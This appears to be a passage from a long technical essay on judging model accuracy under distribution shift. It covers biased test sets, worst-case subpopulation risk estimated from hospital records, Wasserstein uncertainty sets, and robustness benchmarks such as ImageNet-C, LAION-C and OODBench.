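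Waymo's mileage is a complete record of its own past service, so sampling becomes a problem only when someone applies the record elsewhere. The miles come from five metropolitan areas, and Waymo notes that none of them gets appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. If the record were applied to a winter in Minneapolis, w would be large.

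Human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes, which it adjusts to the areas where its cars drive most, is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A pooled result can also hide an exception. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin in the independent study.

RAND's calculation uses a national average as its benchmark, but Waymo advises against comparing its cars with one. A national average mixes different roads, and it can count crashes differently from a fleet's record. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, each with its own mileage. For 2022, Waymo gives national rates of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the vehicle rate is the fair comparison.

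Tests also may not be independent. When a blackout stalls hundreds of cars, the stops share a cause, so the fleet's miles that day amount to far fewer independent tests than the number of miles driven. A software update raises a related problem, because the miles before it tested a different version of the system. Developers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but the strength of that argument depends on what they changed.

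### An identity for the error of a biased sample

Most image datasets are not random samples. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, dataset makers typically choose a list of categories, sometimes set a number of images for each, and fill the categories from search engines or with a camera. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. A quota sample can match the population on the variables the collector controls and still misrepresent it on the rest. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed this for a hand-picked sample of Italian towns.

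To measure the damage, Goldman and Tsotsos use an identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Consider all N images that a model might receive, of which n are in the test set. Let p̄ be the model's accuracy on all N images and p̂ its accuracy on the test set. Then

(p̂ − p̄)² = ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

- ρ is the correlation, across all N images, between being in the test set and being an image that the model gets right. If the collector tends to pick easy images, ρ is positive and the test flatters the model.
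- (N − n)/n is the sample-size factor. It falls to zero when the test set contains every image.
- σ² is the variance of correctness, equal to p̄(1 − p̄). It is largest, at 1/4, for a model that is right half the time.

The identity is algebraic and holds for any way of choosing the images. Goldman and Tsotsos average both sides over repeated selections to get the mean squared error. In a simple random sample, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), which cancels the N in the sample-size factor. The error therefore depends on n and hardly at all on population size, which is why a poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one.

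In their main example, Goldman and Tsotsos suppose that the test set contains half the population, ρ is 0.1 and σ² is 1/4. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. These numbers describe a model that is right on 50% of all images but has a measured accuracy of 55%, because each image it gets right has a 55% chance of being in the test set and each image it gets wrong has a 45% chance. A random sample of only 100 images has the same mean squared error, since 1/4 divided by 100 is also 0.0025.

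### Are image test sets close to useless?

From this example Goldman and Tsotsos infer that estimating accuracy to within 5 points requires testing on at least half the population. If there are 10^20 possible images, that is 5 × 10^19 images. No dataset will ever be that large, and they conclude that there is no theoretical basis for using withheld test sets as evidence of real-world performance.

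The figure of 5 × 10^19 does not follow, because it holds ρ at 0.1 for every sample size. At the assumed variance, the paper's bound on the average of ρ² is n/(N − n) for any sample smaller than half the population. If a test set holds a tiny share of all images, nearly every image is outside it, whether the model gets that image right or wrong, so membership can correlate only slightly with correctness.

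For a sample of a billion images out of 10^20, the bound keeps the correlation ρ below about 0.000003. A correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the sample is at least about 1% of the population, or 10^18 images. Goldman and Tsotsos take the bound from Meng, who warns against choosing impossible values in this way. In Meng's example, which is almost the same, the correlation cannot exceed 0.1005 with a 1% sample and even odds.

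A more stable measure of bias is how strongly the collection favours images that the model gets right. Let k be the chance that such an image enters the test set, divided by the chance for an image that the model gets wrong. Then, apart from random error,

p̂ / (1 − p̂) = k × p̄ / (1 − p̄)

In the example, k is 55/45, or about 1.22. For a model whose true accuracy is 50%, a test set of 10,000 images with the same k would also give a measured accuracy of about 55%, with little random error. So testing half the population gives no better an estimate here than testing 10,000 images. If k is close to 1, 10,000 images are enough to estimate accuracy to well within 5 points, however many images exist.

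Goldman and Tsotsos's second argument doesn't depend on the value 0.1. They put the largest possible ρ² into the formula and find that the mean squared error can be as large as σ² for any sample smaller than half the population. This is correct, but the bound covers even a collector who picks only images that the model gets right. It shows that a test score comes with no guarantee unless one knows something about how the images were chosen, not that the error on ordinary test sets is nearly that large.

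They do cite evidence of real bias, including a study in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even though the researchers had collected these by the original procedure. The size of such drops has to be measured and may differ between tasks.

Their case is stronger in the domains they limit it to, where someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold. Suppose a model fails rarely, and its successes are k times as likely as its failures to enter the test set. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3k/n instead of 3/n. A k of 1.22 would barely matter. But if photographers mostly stay indoors in fog, and the model fails mainly in fog, k could be 100, and the tester would need 100 times as many tests without a failure to reach the same limit. If nobody photographs the dangerous condition, no number of such tests is enough to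 show that the failure rate is below the threshold.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This examination can expose a faulty shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them. But it does not produce a failure rate, and safety standards set their limits as rates.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

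Meng writes that with biased samples, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If a developer doubles a dataset by repeating the same searches on the same websites, k stays the same but random error shrinks, so the reported confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

The error from a biased sample can be measured in surveys when an election or census later reveals the true value. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference in a large survey, a correlation (ρ) of about −0.005. Meng calculates that with this correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10.

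A test set contains no record of the images that the collector passed over, so only a comparison with outside information can reveal selection bias. Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test images right. The same result could come from a true accuracy close to 95% if the collection was fair, or about 86% if images that the model gets right were three times as likely to enter the set.

Reweighting, which Leest and colleagues used on customer records, can reduce the bias if there are reliable outside figures for how common each group of images is in use. It cannot correct a bias within a group, for example if all the night photographs show well-lit streets. It also cannot represent images that had no chance of selection. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that when a dataset comes from the internet, these include every image that is not online.

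One could also take a random sample in one domain, use it to measure the bias of the usual collection method, and assume the bias is similar in other domains. Goldman and Tsotsos mention this but see no evidence yet for the assumption. For applying a bias estimate from one domain to another, k is better than ρ, because the possible values of ρ depend on how much of the population the sample covers.

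### Where near-random samples are possible

Goldman and Tsotsos concede that some settings avoid the problem. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection serves as a random sample of the X-rays a model would receive there. The number of conceivable X-rays is irrelevant, because the hospital's equipment and patients determine which ones the model receives.

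Such a sample can support useful claims. Suppose the hospital takes 40,000 X-rays in a year and doctors establish the correct reading of each. If a model misreads 2% of them, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points. If it misreads none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is below the strictest limit for occasional use. Several X-rays of the same patient are not fully independent, so the real margins would be somewhat wider. The sample would still be far too small to verify limits like the one for continuous operation without [methods that need fewer samples for rare events].

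The result holds for one hospital, for as long as its patients and equipment stay much the same. The pandemic that made Michigan's sepsis alerts unreliable would have broken that condition within weeks. Applying the result to a neighbouring hospital also assumes that its X-rays follow the same distribution, which may be false if it has a different scanner or a specialist cancer ward.

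## Estimating worst-case performance from a single existing dataset

Before using a model outside the hospital that tested it, people need to know how badly it could perform under other conditions, but collecting new data to find out can be expensive. Subbaswamy and colleagues show how to get part of the answer from existing records. A large dataset contains many smaller groups of patients, some of which resemble the patients or medical practice at another hospital. Their method searches for the group of a given size on which the model performs worst.

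### What may shift and what stays fixed

The tester first sorts the variables into three sets. The fixed variables, Z, keep the distribution they have in the data. The shifting variables, W, may become more or less common among patients with the same Z. The remaining variables, V, depend on the other two in the same way as before. The joint distribution then has three factors, and only the middle one changes:

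P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

To study a change in how often doctors order a blood test, for example, a tester can put the order in W and the patient's age and disease status in Z. The result describes a real change of policy only if Z includes everything that influences both the order and its consequences. If doctors tend to test patients who look pale and nobody records paleness, a subsample with more tests also contains more pale patients, and the estimate mixes the effect of more testing with the effect of having more pale patients.

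Next the tester chooses a fraction of the data, such as half, and looks for the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss. In the following example, a diagnostic model has different error rates in four groups, each containing a quarter of the patients.

| Group | Error rate | In the worst half if anything may shift? | In the worst half if the age mix stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, untested | 2% | No | No |
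| Young, tested | 5% | No | Yes |
| Old, untested | 10% | Yes | No |
| Old, tested | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Average error | 11.75% | 20% | 17.5% |

If anything may shift, the worst half consists of all the old patients, and the error rate is 20%. If the age mix must stay fixed, half of the subsample has to be young, so the worst half consists of the tested patients of both ages, and the error rate is 17.5%. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital that keeps its present patients but starts testing all of them.

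A tester who picked patients one by one could reach an error rate of 23.5%, twice the average, by putting every misdiagnosed patient in the same half. That half doesn't describe a real population, because hospitals don't admit patients according to whether a model will misdiagnose them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes the tail of individual losses from the tail of average losses across groups, and only the second gives the risk of the worst subpopulation.

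### The objective and its dual

Let μ(W, Z) be the expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and let h(W, Z), a number between 0 and 1, be the share of those patients that goes into the subsample. Let α be the chosen fraction (Subbaswamy and colleagues write it as 1 − α). The worst-case risk is

R_α = sup over h of (1/α) × E[ h(W, Z) μ(W, Z) ]

subject to E[ h(W, Z) | Z ] = α for every value of Z

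The constraint keeps the mix of Z fixed by requiring the same fraction of patients at each value of Z, for example half of the young and half of the old. Since h is at most 1, no value of W can become more than 1/α times as common among patients with the same Z, and this limit defines the uncertainty set.

In the example, the worst quarter has an error rate of 30% if anything may shift. If the age mix stays fixed, the worst quarter's error rate is no higher than the worst half's, because everyone in that half already has the test.

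Searching through every possible h is impractical, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual:

R_α = E[ (1/α) × max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) + η(Z) ]

Here η(Z) is a cut-off chosen so that a fraction α of patients with a given Z have an expected loss above it. For the young patients in the example, any cut-off from 2% to 5% works. With 2%, the formula gives 2 × ½ × 3 + 2 = 5%. For the old patients, a cut-off of 10% gives 2 × ½ × 20 + 10 = 30%. The average of the two is 17.5%, as before.

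### Why the estimate needs a correction

The tester can see whether the model misdiagnosed each patient, but has to estimate μ because it is an average. With four large groups, the error rate in each group is a good estimate. With exact age and dozens of other variables, hardly any two patients are alike, so the tester has to train a second model to predict the loss from W and Z, and a third to predict the cut-off. Such models tend to pull extreme predictions towards the average, which hides the small regions where losses are high. If the tester inserts the predictions directly into the dual, these errors carry over into the result and shrink only slowly as the dataset grows.

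The "debiased" estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues corrects for this. It splits the data into parts, trains the auxiliary models on all parts but one, and uses them to select the worst patients in the remaining part. It then adds the average difference between these patients' actual and predicted loss to the estimate. If the second model predicts an error rate of 18% for them and the actual rate is 21%, the estimate rises by 3 points.

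When the selection has the right size at every value of Z, the corrected estimate is the observed error rate among the selected patients. Bad predictions affect it only if they select the wrong patients. Mix-ups near the cut-off barely change the estimate, because the patients on either side have almost the same expected loss. This is why the error of the final estimate can shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, even if the auxiliary models improve more slowly. The remaining mix-ups make the diagnostic model's worst-case error look too low, since no other subsample of the same size and mix can have a higher expected loss than the worst one.

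In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), an extended version of a 2021 paper, Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that this estimator is not debiased, because it estimates the cut-off separately and would need a second correction for errors in the cut-off. They may be right that the published proof misapplies a theorem, but their objection to the estimator itself seems mistaken. The true cut-off minimises the dual expression, and a small error near a minimum has almost no effect on the result.

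Estimating performance on a small fraction of patients takes a lot of data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the same kind of tail average to protect subgroups when AI agents revise their own software. It shows that in the worst case the estimation error shrinks no faster than 1/√(αN), where α is the fraction and N is the size of the dataset. In effect, only the patients in the tail count toward the sample size. With 10,000 patients and a fraction of 1%, the tail has 100 patients, and an estimated error rate of 20% would have a margin of about 8 percentage points either way.

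Wrong labels are another problem, because a correct prediction looks like a failure when its label is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) discards a fixed share of the records, those with the highest losses, before searching for the worst subpopulation among the rest. This protects model training against bad records. In a safety test, however, it could remove the failures the tester wants to find, so it is better to have someone check the records.

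### A test at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on models that diagnose sepsis. They had records of 278,947 emergency department visits at Hospital A, 2.1% of which involved sepsis, and evaluated the models on 10,000 patients held out from training. The variable they allowed to shift was whether doctors had ordered a particular lab test, while demographics and disease status stayed fixed.

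Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, a hospital in the same health network with similar patients. In Hospital A's data, the worst subsample reaches an ordering rate of 23% when the fraction is 0.39. The researchers therefore expected the accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the estimated worst case at that fraction. The actual accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval.

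Accuracy far below the estimate at Hospital B would have meant that either the estimate was wrong or the hospitals differed in something the calculation held fixed. The match rules out a large failure of this kind for one model and one pair of related hospitals, but it doesn't show how often the limit holds elsewhere. Even if 30 randomly chosen hospitals showed no violations, a violation rate of up to 10% would still be plausible by the rule of three.

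The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. A real hospital reaches the worst case only if its habits differ from Hospital A's in nearly the most harmful way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect of a new mix of groups depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. In the four-group example, raising the share of old patients from 50% to 70% adds 3.3 points to the average error, and lowering it to 30% removes 3.3 points. So Hospital B's habits may happen to be close to the worst possible, or some other difference may have lowered its accuracy to about the same level. The forecast was also easy to get roughly right. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that even a doubled ordering rate lowers this model's accuracy only slightly, so a forecast of no change would also have been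 close.

The fraction of 0.39 came from Hospital B's ordering rate. A hospital can look up its own rate before it adopts a model, without knowing any diagnoses, but a developer without a particular hospital in mind must guess. Knowing the overall rate also isn't enough to prove that a hospital lies within the uncertainty set. A fraction of 0.39 allows test orders to become at most about 2.6 times as common among patients with the same demographics and disease status. The overall rate rose by a factor of 2.1, but the rate for some of these groups could have tripled.

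Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare disease. Since 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, a model that never raised an alarm would have been right 97.9% of the time. Its accuracy would be the same in every worst subsample, because disease status stays fixed. The method also allows a loss that counts a missed case more heavily than a false alarm, which would be more informative.

The researchers also compared the model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that clinicians already use. On the subsamples where the model did worst, it was still more accurate than qSOFA. This is reassuring, but qSOFA may be better for other patients. To find them, a tester could repeat the analysis using the model's loss minus qSOFA's as the loss.

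Studies of other hospitals suggest that results from one pair may not generalise. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding which subgroups lose accuracy when a model moves to a new site, and why. In its hospital case, average accuracy fell by 6.1%, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted one input variable differently. A search over test-ordering habits would not have revealed this. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measured how vulnerable patient subgroups are to disagreement between models that perform about equally well. The measure ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, and the paper recommends repeating the audit at each site.

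### How large a shift is plausible?

In the 2021 version of their paper, Li, Namkoong and Xia consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, without fixing any variables. The tester chooses the attributes that define these subpopulations, which include combinations that nobody thought to check, such as one ethnic group within one age band. Conversely, they also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest fraction whose worst case stays within it. In the four-group example, if the highest acceptable error rate is 15%, that fraction is 75%.

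They applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, every model's squared error was about six times its average. The researchers chose 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up that share of the data.

A second test used four models that classify land use in satellite images. All were about 60% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013, but the model with the best average loss on these images did not have the best worst-case estimate. The model with the best worst-case estimate was the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa it reached 38% against 31% to 33%. So a worst-case estimate can help to choose between models, although this was a single comparison, and the most accurate model came from a family already known to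 be robust.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) argue in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that it is hard to choose a plausible fraction. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. For any fraction below 0.27, the worst subsample contains only tested healthy patients and untested sick patients, which would not happen in a real hospital. The same problem may affect the sepsis experiment, in which a model designed to withstand changes in test ordering was significantly better than the ordinary one only at fractions of 0.1 or less. Since 11% of patients had the test, subsamples that small can consist almost entirely of tested patients.

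Thams and colleagues instead describe a shift with a few numbers that a doctor can judge. These numbers change the log-odds of a test, which is the logarithm of the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. An evaluator can use separate numbers for the two groups and limit how far those numbers differ.

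Finding the worst shift of this kind by reweighting the data is unreliable, because the search tends to pick shifts whose estimated harm is too high by chance. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the original distribution with a quadratic function of the shift. They tested both approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial images of faces. In this test, 31 numbers described the changes in attributes such as baldness and lipstick.

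| | Accuracy predicted at the chosen shift | Actual accuracy at that shift |
|---|---|---|
| Search by reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| Search by quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The original accuracy was 91.2%, so the quadratic approximation found the more harmful shift and predicted its effect better. These results are for small shifts, and when the researchers allowed shifts four times as large, the average accuracy drop grew from about 4 points to 23. The result therefore still depends on a limit the tester sets, but it is easier to discuss whether a hospital might test half of its healthy patients than whether 0.2 is a sensible fraction.

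### When errors matter only through decisions

The three methods so far look for shifts that raise the average loss per person. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, argue that this can be the wrong target when a model helps allocate a scarce resource. Suppose an emergency room has a limited supply of a treatment. The model predicts outcomes badly for some patients who almost never need the treatment, and moderately well for others whose needs vary a lot. A search for the highest prediction error would fill the emergency room with the first group, even though nearly any allocation is fine for them and a surge of the second group would do more harm.

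Ren and colleagues tested this on US census data, treating each state as a group of people among whom a policymaker distributes a limited benefit. In one task, where the model predicted who had a low income, the loss from misallocated benefits under the shift that was worst for accuracy averaged only 14% of the loss under the shift that was worst for allocation. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case loss about sevenfold.

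Allocation also makes the calculation harder, because whether one patient gets a bed depends on who else arrives that day. Ren and colleagues let both the mix of groups and the mix of people within each group shift, which can represent a flu season that brings many similar patients at once. An exact search is usually infeasible, so they use an approximate one, which understates the worst case whenever it falls short of the true maximum. Its theoretical guarantee is only about 37% of that maximum, but in trials with groups of eight people it usually reached more than 80% of the value a slower solver found.

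### Events missing from the data

All of these methods reweight existing records, as Leest and colleagues did with customer data. Each kind of record gets the weight q/p, where p is its probability in the data and q is its probability in the new setting. If p is zero, there is no record to reweight, so emergency department records cannot substitute for intensive care records. The worst-case figure doesn't reveal this problem, because it is the same whether the model is next used in another emergency department or in an intensive care unit.

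Events that are almost missing from the dataset cause a similar problem. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 emergency patients spent more than a day on a ventilator, while 40% of intensive care patients did. Each of the five records would need a weight of 800, so five people would represent two-fifths of the intensive care population. If the model happened to get all five right, its estimated performance would look excellent.

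The satellite test shows that a worst-case estimate can be useful for inputs its data doesn't cover. Reweighting images from 2002 to 2013 could not exactly reproduce a later collection with images from 2016, yet the estimate still favoured the model that did best on that collection. This depended on the later images resembling the earlier ones in ways that affected the models' performance, which the earlier images alone could not confirm.

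Newer work makes such assumptions explicit. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes a limit on the ratio q/p, then stress-tests that assumption in simulations by moving part of the new population to a region with few original records. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies cases where the available data only partly determine the worst-case risk, and examines the best guarantee any algorithm could give. It also states that generalising under a shift is impossible without further assumptions about the test distribution.

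### Moving records instead of reweighting them

An uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance can include inputs that the data lack. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If a tester takes 10% of the emergency records and changes the time on a ventilator from 1 day to 21, the average move across all the records is 2 days. The new distribution is therefore 2 days from the original, even though no original record had a value of 21. Many other common measures of difference compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that sets based on such measures can contain only distributions over outcomes already in the data.

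This reach comes from assumptions. If the expected loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then for any distribution Q within a distance r of the original P,

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L × r

Suppose the tester believes that each extra day on a ventilator adds at most half a percentage point to the error rate. Moving 10% of the records by 20 days then adds at most 1 point to the average error. But if the model's error rate is 40 points higher in the third week, the average rises by 4 points. The tester cannot tell from emergency records which of these is true, because L has to hold where there are no data.

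The tester must also decide how to measure distance, for example how many days on a ventilator are equivalent to ten years of age. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) shows that the worst case also depends heavily on the tester's choice of the radius r and the set of records that could exist. The worst case is the ordinary average over the data when r is zero, and the single worst record the tester considers possible when r is large enough.

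*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines moving records with reweighting them. It assigns a penalty to each and finds the lowest-penalty change that raises the loss to a chosen level. The method doesn't require fixing the size of the uncertainty set in advance, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage of such measures. On census data, which model was more stable depended on the penalties. A model trained to resist altered inputs was more stable when the penalty for moving records was low, and a model trained to emphasise high-loss cases was more stable when the penalty for reweighting was low.

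In Blanchet and colleagues' main set-up, a record keeps its label when its features change. This makes sense for measurement errors, since a mistyped blood pressure does not change the patient's illness. It also helps test whether a model depends on something it should ignore. The researchers found that two income models were sensitive to a variable marking people as American Indian. When they checked accuracy by racial group, one model's accuracy fell from 82% to 72% in the worst group.

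For a new population, the assumption that the original labels still apply can be badly wrong. If a tester changes a person's working week from 10 hours to 50 but keeps the label "low income", the test counts a sensible prediction of higher income as an error. The test can also count a wrong prediction as correct when the true answer changes but the model still predicts the old one. For example, a tester might alter an emergency patient's record to represent a patient in the third week on a ventilator, who may have a different illness, but the altered record still carries the old diagnosis.

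*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds the extra loss in a new environment for two training methods that use Wasserstein distances, accounting for the finite size of the original dataset. Developers can use such results to see how much a guarantee weakens as the new environment differs more from the original. The results do not supply the missing diagnoses, so a claim about intensive care still needs either records from intensive care or a medical reason to believe that the model's errors change slowly between the two settings.

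## Benchmarks built from altered or held-out inputs

Reweighting data cannot produce inputs that the data lack, so testers often make unfamiliar inputs from the data they have. They can alter inputs, for example by blurring photographs, or withhold a distinct part of the data from training and test on it.

### Altering inputs and withholding them

An altered input usually keeps its label. A blurred photo of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. The tester can therefore create a labelled test set with almost no extra work, increase the alteration in steps, and compare a model's answers on the same picture before and after. This works even on a finished model whose training data is secret. However, the inputs are artificial, and a strong alteration can destroy the information needed to answer correctly.

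Inputs withheld from training are real and have real labels. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) builds benchmarks by choosing which property of each example to measure and which values of that property to withhold. It applies this method to about 45,000 driving scenes from a public Waymo dataset, in which a model must predict where road users will move. One benchmark withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest safety relevance, and another withholds unusual road layouts. The third withholds the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, whom human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and then deletes these road users from the test scenes.

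In the third benchmark, the error in the predicted final position, averaged over five predictors, was 21% higher on the withheld scenes than on familiar ones. With a random split, the difference was 0.6%. But the rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%, probably because the deletion left fewer road users to collide with. A score can therefore improve under a shift for reasons unrelated to robustness.

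Withholding a region also requires training a new model without it. The result describes the training method more than the finished product, which is usually trained on all the data its developer has.

### How ImageNet-C became familiar

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, was for years the standard test with altered images. It applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as pixelation to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Most models of that period were trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs, which lacked these effects, and many that did well on ImageNet performed poorly on the altered versions.

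Newer vision models are trained on hundreds of millions of lightly filtered web images, many of them blurry, grainy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's effects and easily found pictures with similar distortions. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model can handle unexpected distortions, or only that it was trained on similar ones. Li, Klein and colleagues also mention that some training methods had improved ImageNet-C scores only because they altered the training images in ways similar to the benchmark's effects.

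### LAION-C: six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues built a replacement from distortions they considered too strange to be common even on the web. They applied six of them, at five strengths each, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, which gave over 130,000 test images. To check that the objects were still recognisable, they further trained a large web-trained model on about 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions.

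| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the image and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
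| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is a search that found ImageNet-C's effects in LAION-400M. They do not report a similar search for LAION-C's distortions, some of which resemble photo mosaics and glitch art. Both are popular online, so the distortions are only relatively new to these models.

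The same models also scored far lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. By itself, this is weak evidence that the images are unfamiliar to the models, since familiar images can also be hard. The last piece of evidence is a statistical distance between image collections, based on the features that a neural network extracts from them. LAION-C was about 70 units from the web images and ImageNet-C about 40.

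The further training may be better evidence than any of these that the distortions were new to the model, although it had another purpose. A model that had already trained heavily on a distortion should gain little from more training on it. This model's average accuracy on the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs barely changed. The experiment also shows that familiarity with distortions can add about 30 percentage points to a robustness score.

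Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students on images distorted in six ways. Each student judged 600 images, seeing each one for 2.5 seconds and then having 2 seconds to choose a category, and earned a bonus for good results. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The best model and the best person were about level on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest level of Vertical Lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on distorted images.

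The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each distortion, so it does not show that any single model beats people on all of them. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision models succeed only on distortions they were trained on.

The models also make different mistakes from people. To measure this, Li and colleagues used error consistency:

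κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and κ measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. Between models and people, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. If a model and a person are each right on 80% of images, they would agree on 68% by chance and on about 81% with a κ of 0.4. Even then, the person would correctly recognise almost half of the images that the model gets wrong. A human supervisor therefore cannot assume that a model will fail only on images that look difficult.

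### Removing drawings from the training data

The effect of overlap between training and test data is clearer when researchers remove the overlapping material from the training set and train again, as they have done for drawings and paintings. Finding blurred pictures in a training set does not prove that they caused a high score.

OpenAI's CLIP learns to match web images with captions. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared it with models of the same design trained only on ImageNet. One version of CLIP was right on 59.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 76.1% for its counterpart. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, CLIP was right on 60.5% and its counterpart on 35.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute at least part of CLIP's strength on such collections to overlap with its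 training data. CLIP did worse on average than the ImageNet models on synthetic alterations, including ImageNet-C, and on deliberate attacks. A model trained on web images therefore does not necessarily learn to handle distorted pictures, even though the web contains them.

An earlier study removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well on drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) point out that this left about 11 million other renditions in the data, so a model could have learned what drawings look like without seeing the ones in the test.

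They therefore labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used the classifiers to extract 57 million photographs from a deduplicated LAION-400M. The classifiers had a precision of 98% on a validation set, so few renditions should remain in the extracted collection. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this collection and on others of the same size.

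| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate as a model trained on random web images. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones, but they are extrapolating from small models that were not very accurate.

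Some of CLIP's ability to generalise was real. A model that had seen only photographs still recognised many drawings, and models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But testers who check for train-test overlap by looking only for copies will miss most of the effect found here. They need to look for images of the same kind, which requires access to the training data.

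### OODBench: hard objects in ordinary photographs

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs rather than artificial images. It contains 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object appears in a photograph. The photographs come from four public datasets, two of them made up of street scenes for self-driving research. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, rated how well each object's name fitted its photograph. An object counted as out-of-distribution if its rating was very low or if the name of something else fitted better, and people checked samples of the result. Typical cases are objects in the background and objects in an unusual form. If both models flagged an object, it went into the harder of two sets.

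Most of the ten vision-language models tested lost 20 to 30 percentage points on the harder set. GPT-4o dropped from 92.0% to 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on these items by about 10 points but lowered it for several others. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

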